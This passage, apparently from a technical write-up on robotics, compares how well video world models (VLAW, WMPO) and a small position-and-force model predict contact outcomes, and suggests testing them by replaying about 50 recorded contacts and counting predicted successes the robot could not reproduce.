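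Contact is the hardest thing for video models of any size to predict. VLAW's refreshed model predicted the correct outcome in 45 of 50 contact clips, which is probably good enough for tasks where contact either works or visibly fails. WMPO's model usually predicted failed insertions correctly, but in one example it was accurate until the last moment, when it failed to predict that the piece would get stuck. Neither test measured contact force.

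For the scratching arm, a small model that predicts position and force is the better starting point. The state vector is short, the user may want to change the reward during a session, and the force sensor provides information that a camera can't. A large video model makes more sense for a household robot that already runs a VLA policy and has to handle many objects and instructions. The two models could also be used together, with the video model showing the user the scene and the small model supplying the predicted force to display beside it.

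Before committing to either model, a team can record about 50 contacts on the robot, including many failures, and replay the same commands in each model. The most useful measure is how often a model shows a success where the robot failed, because a user would approve those clips even though the robot could not reproduce them.
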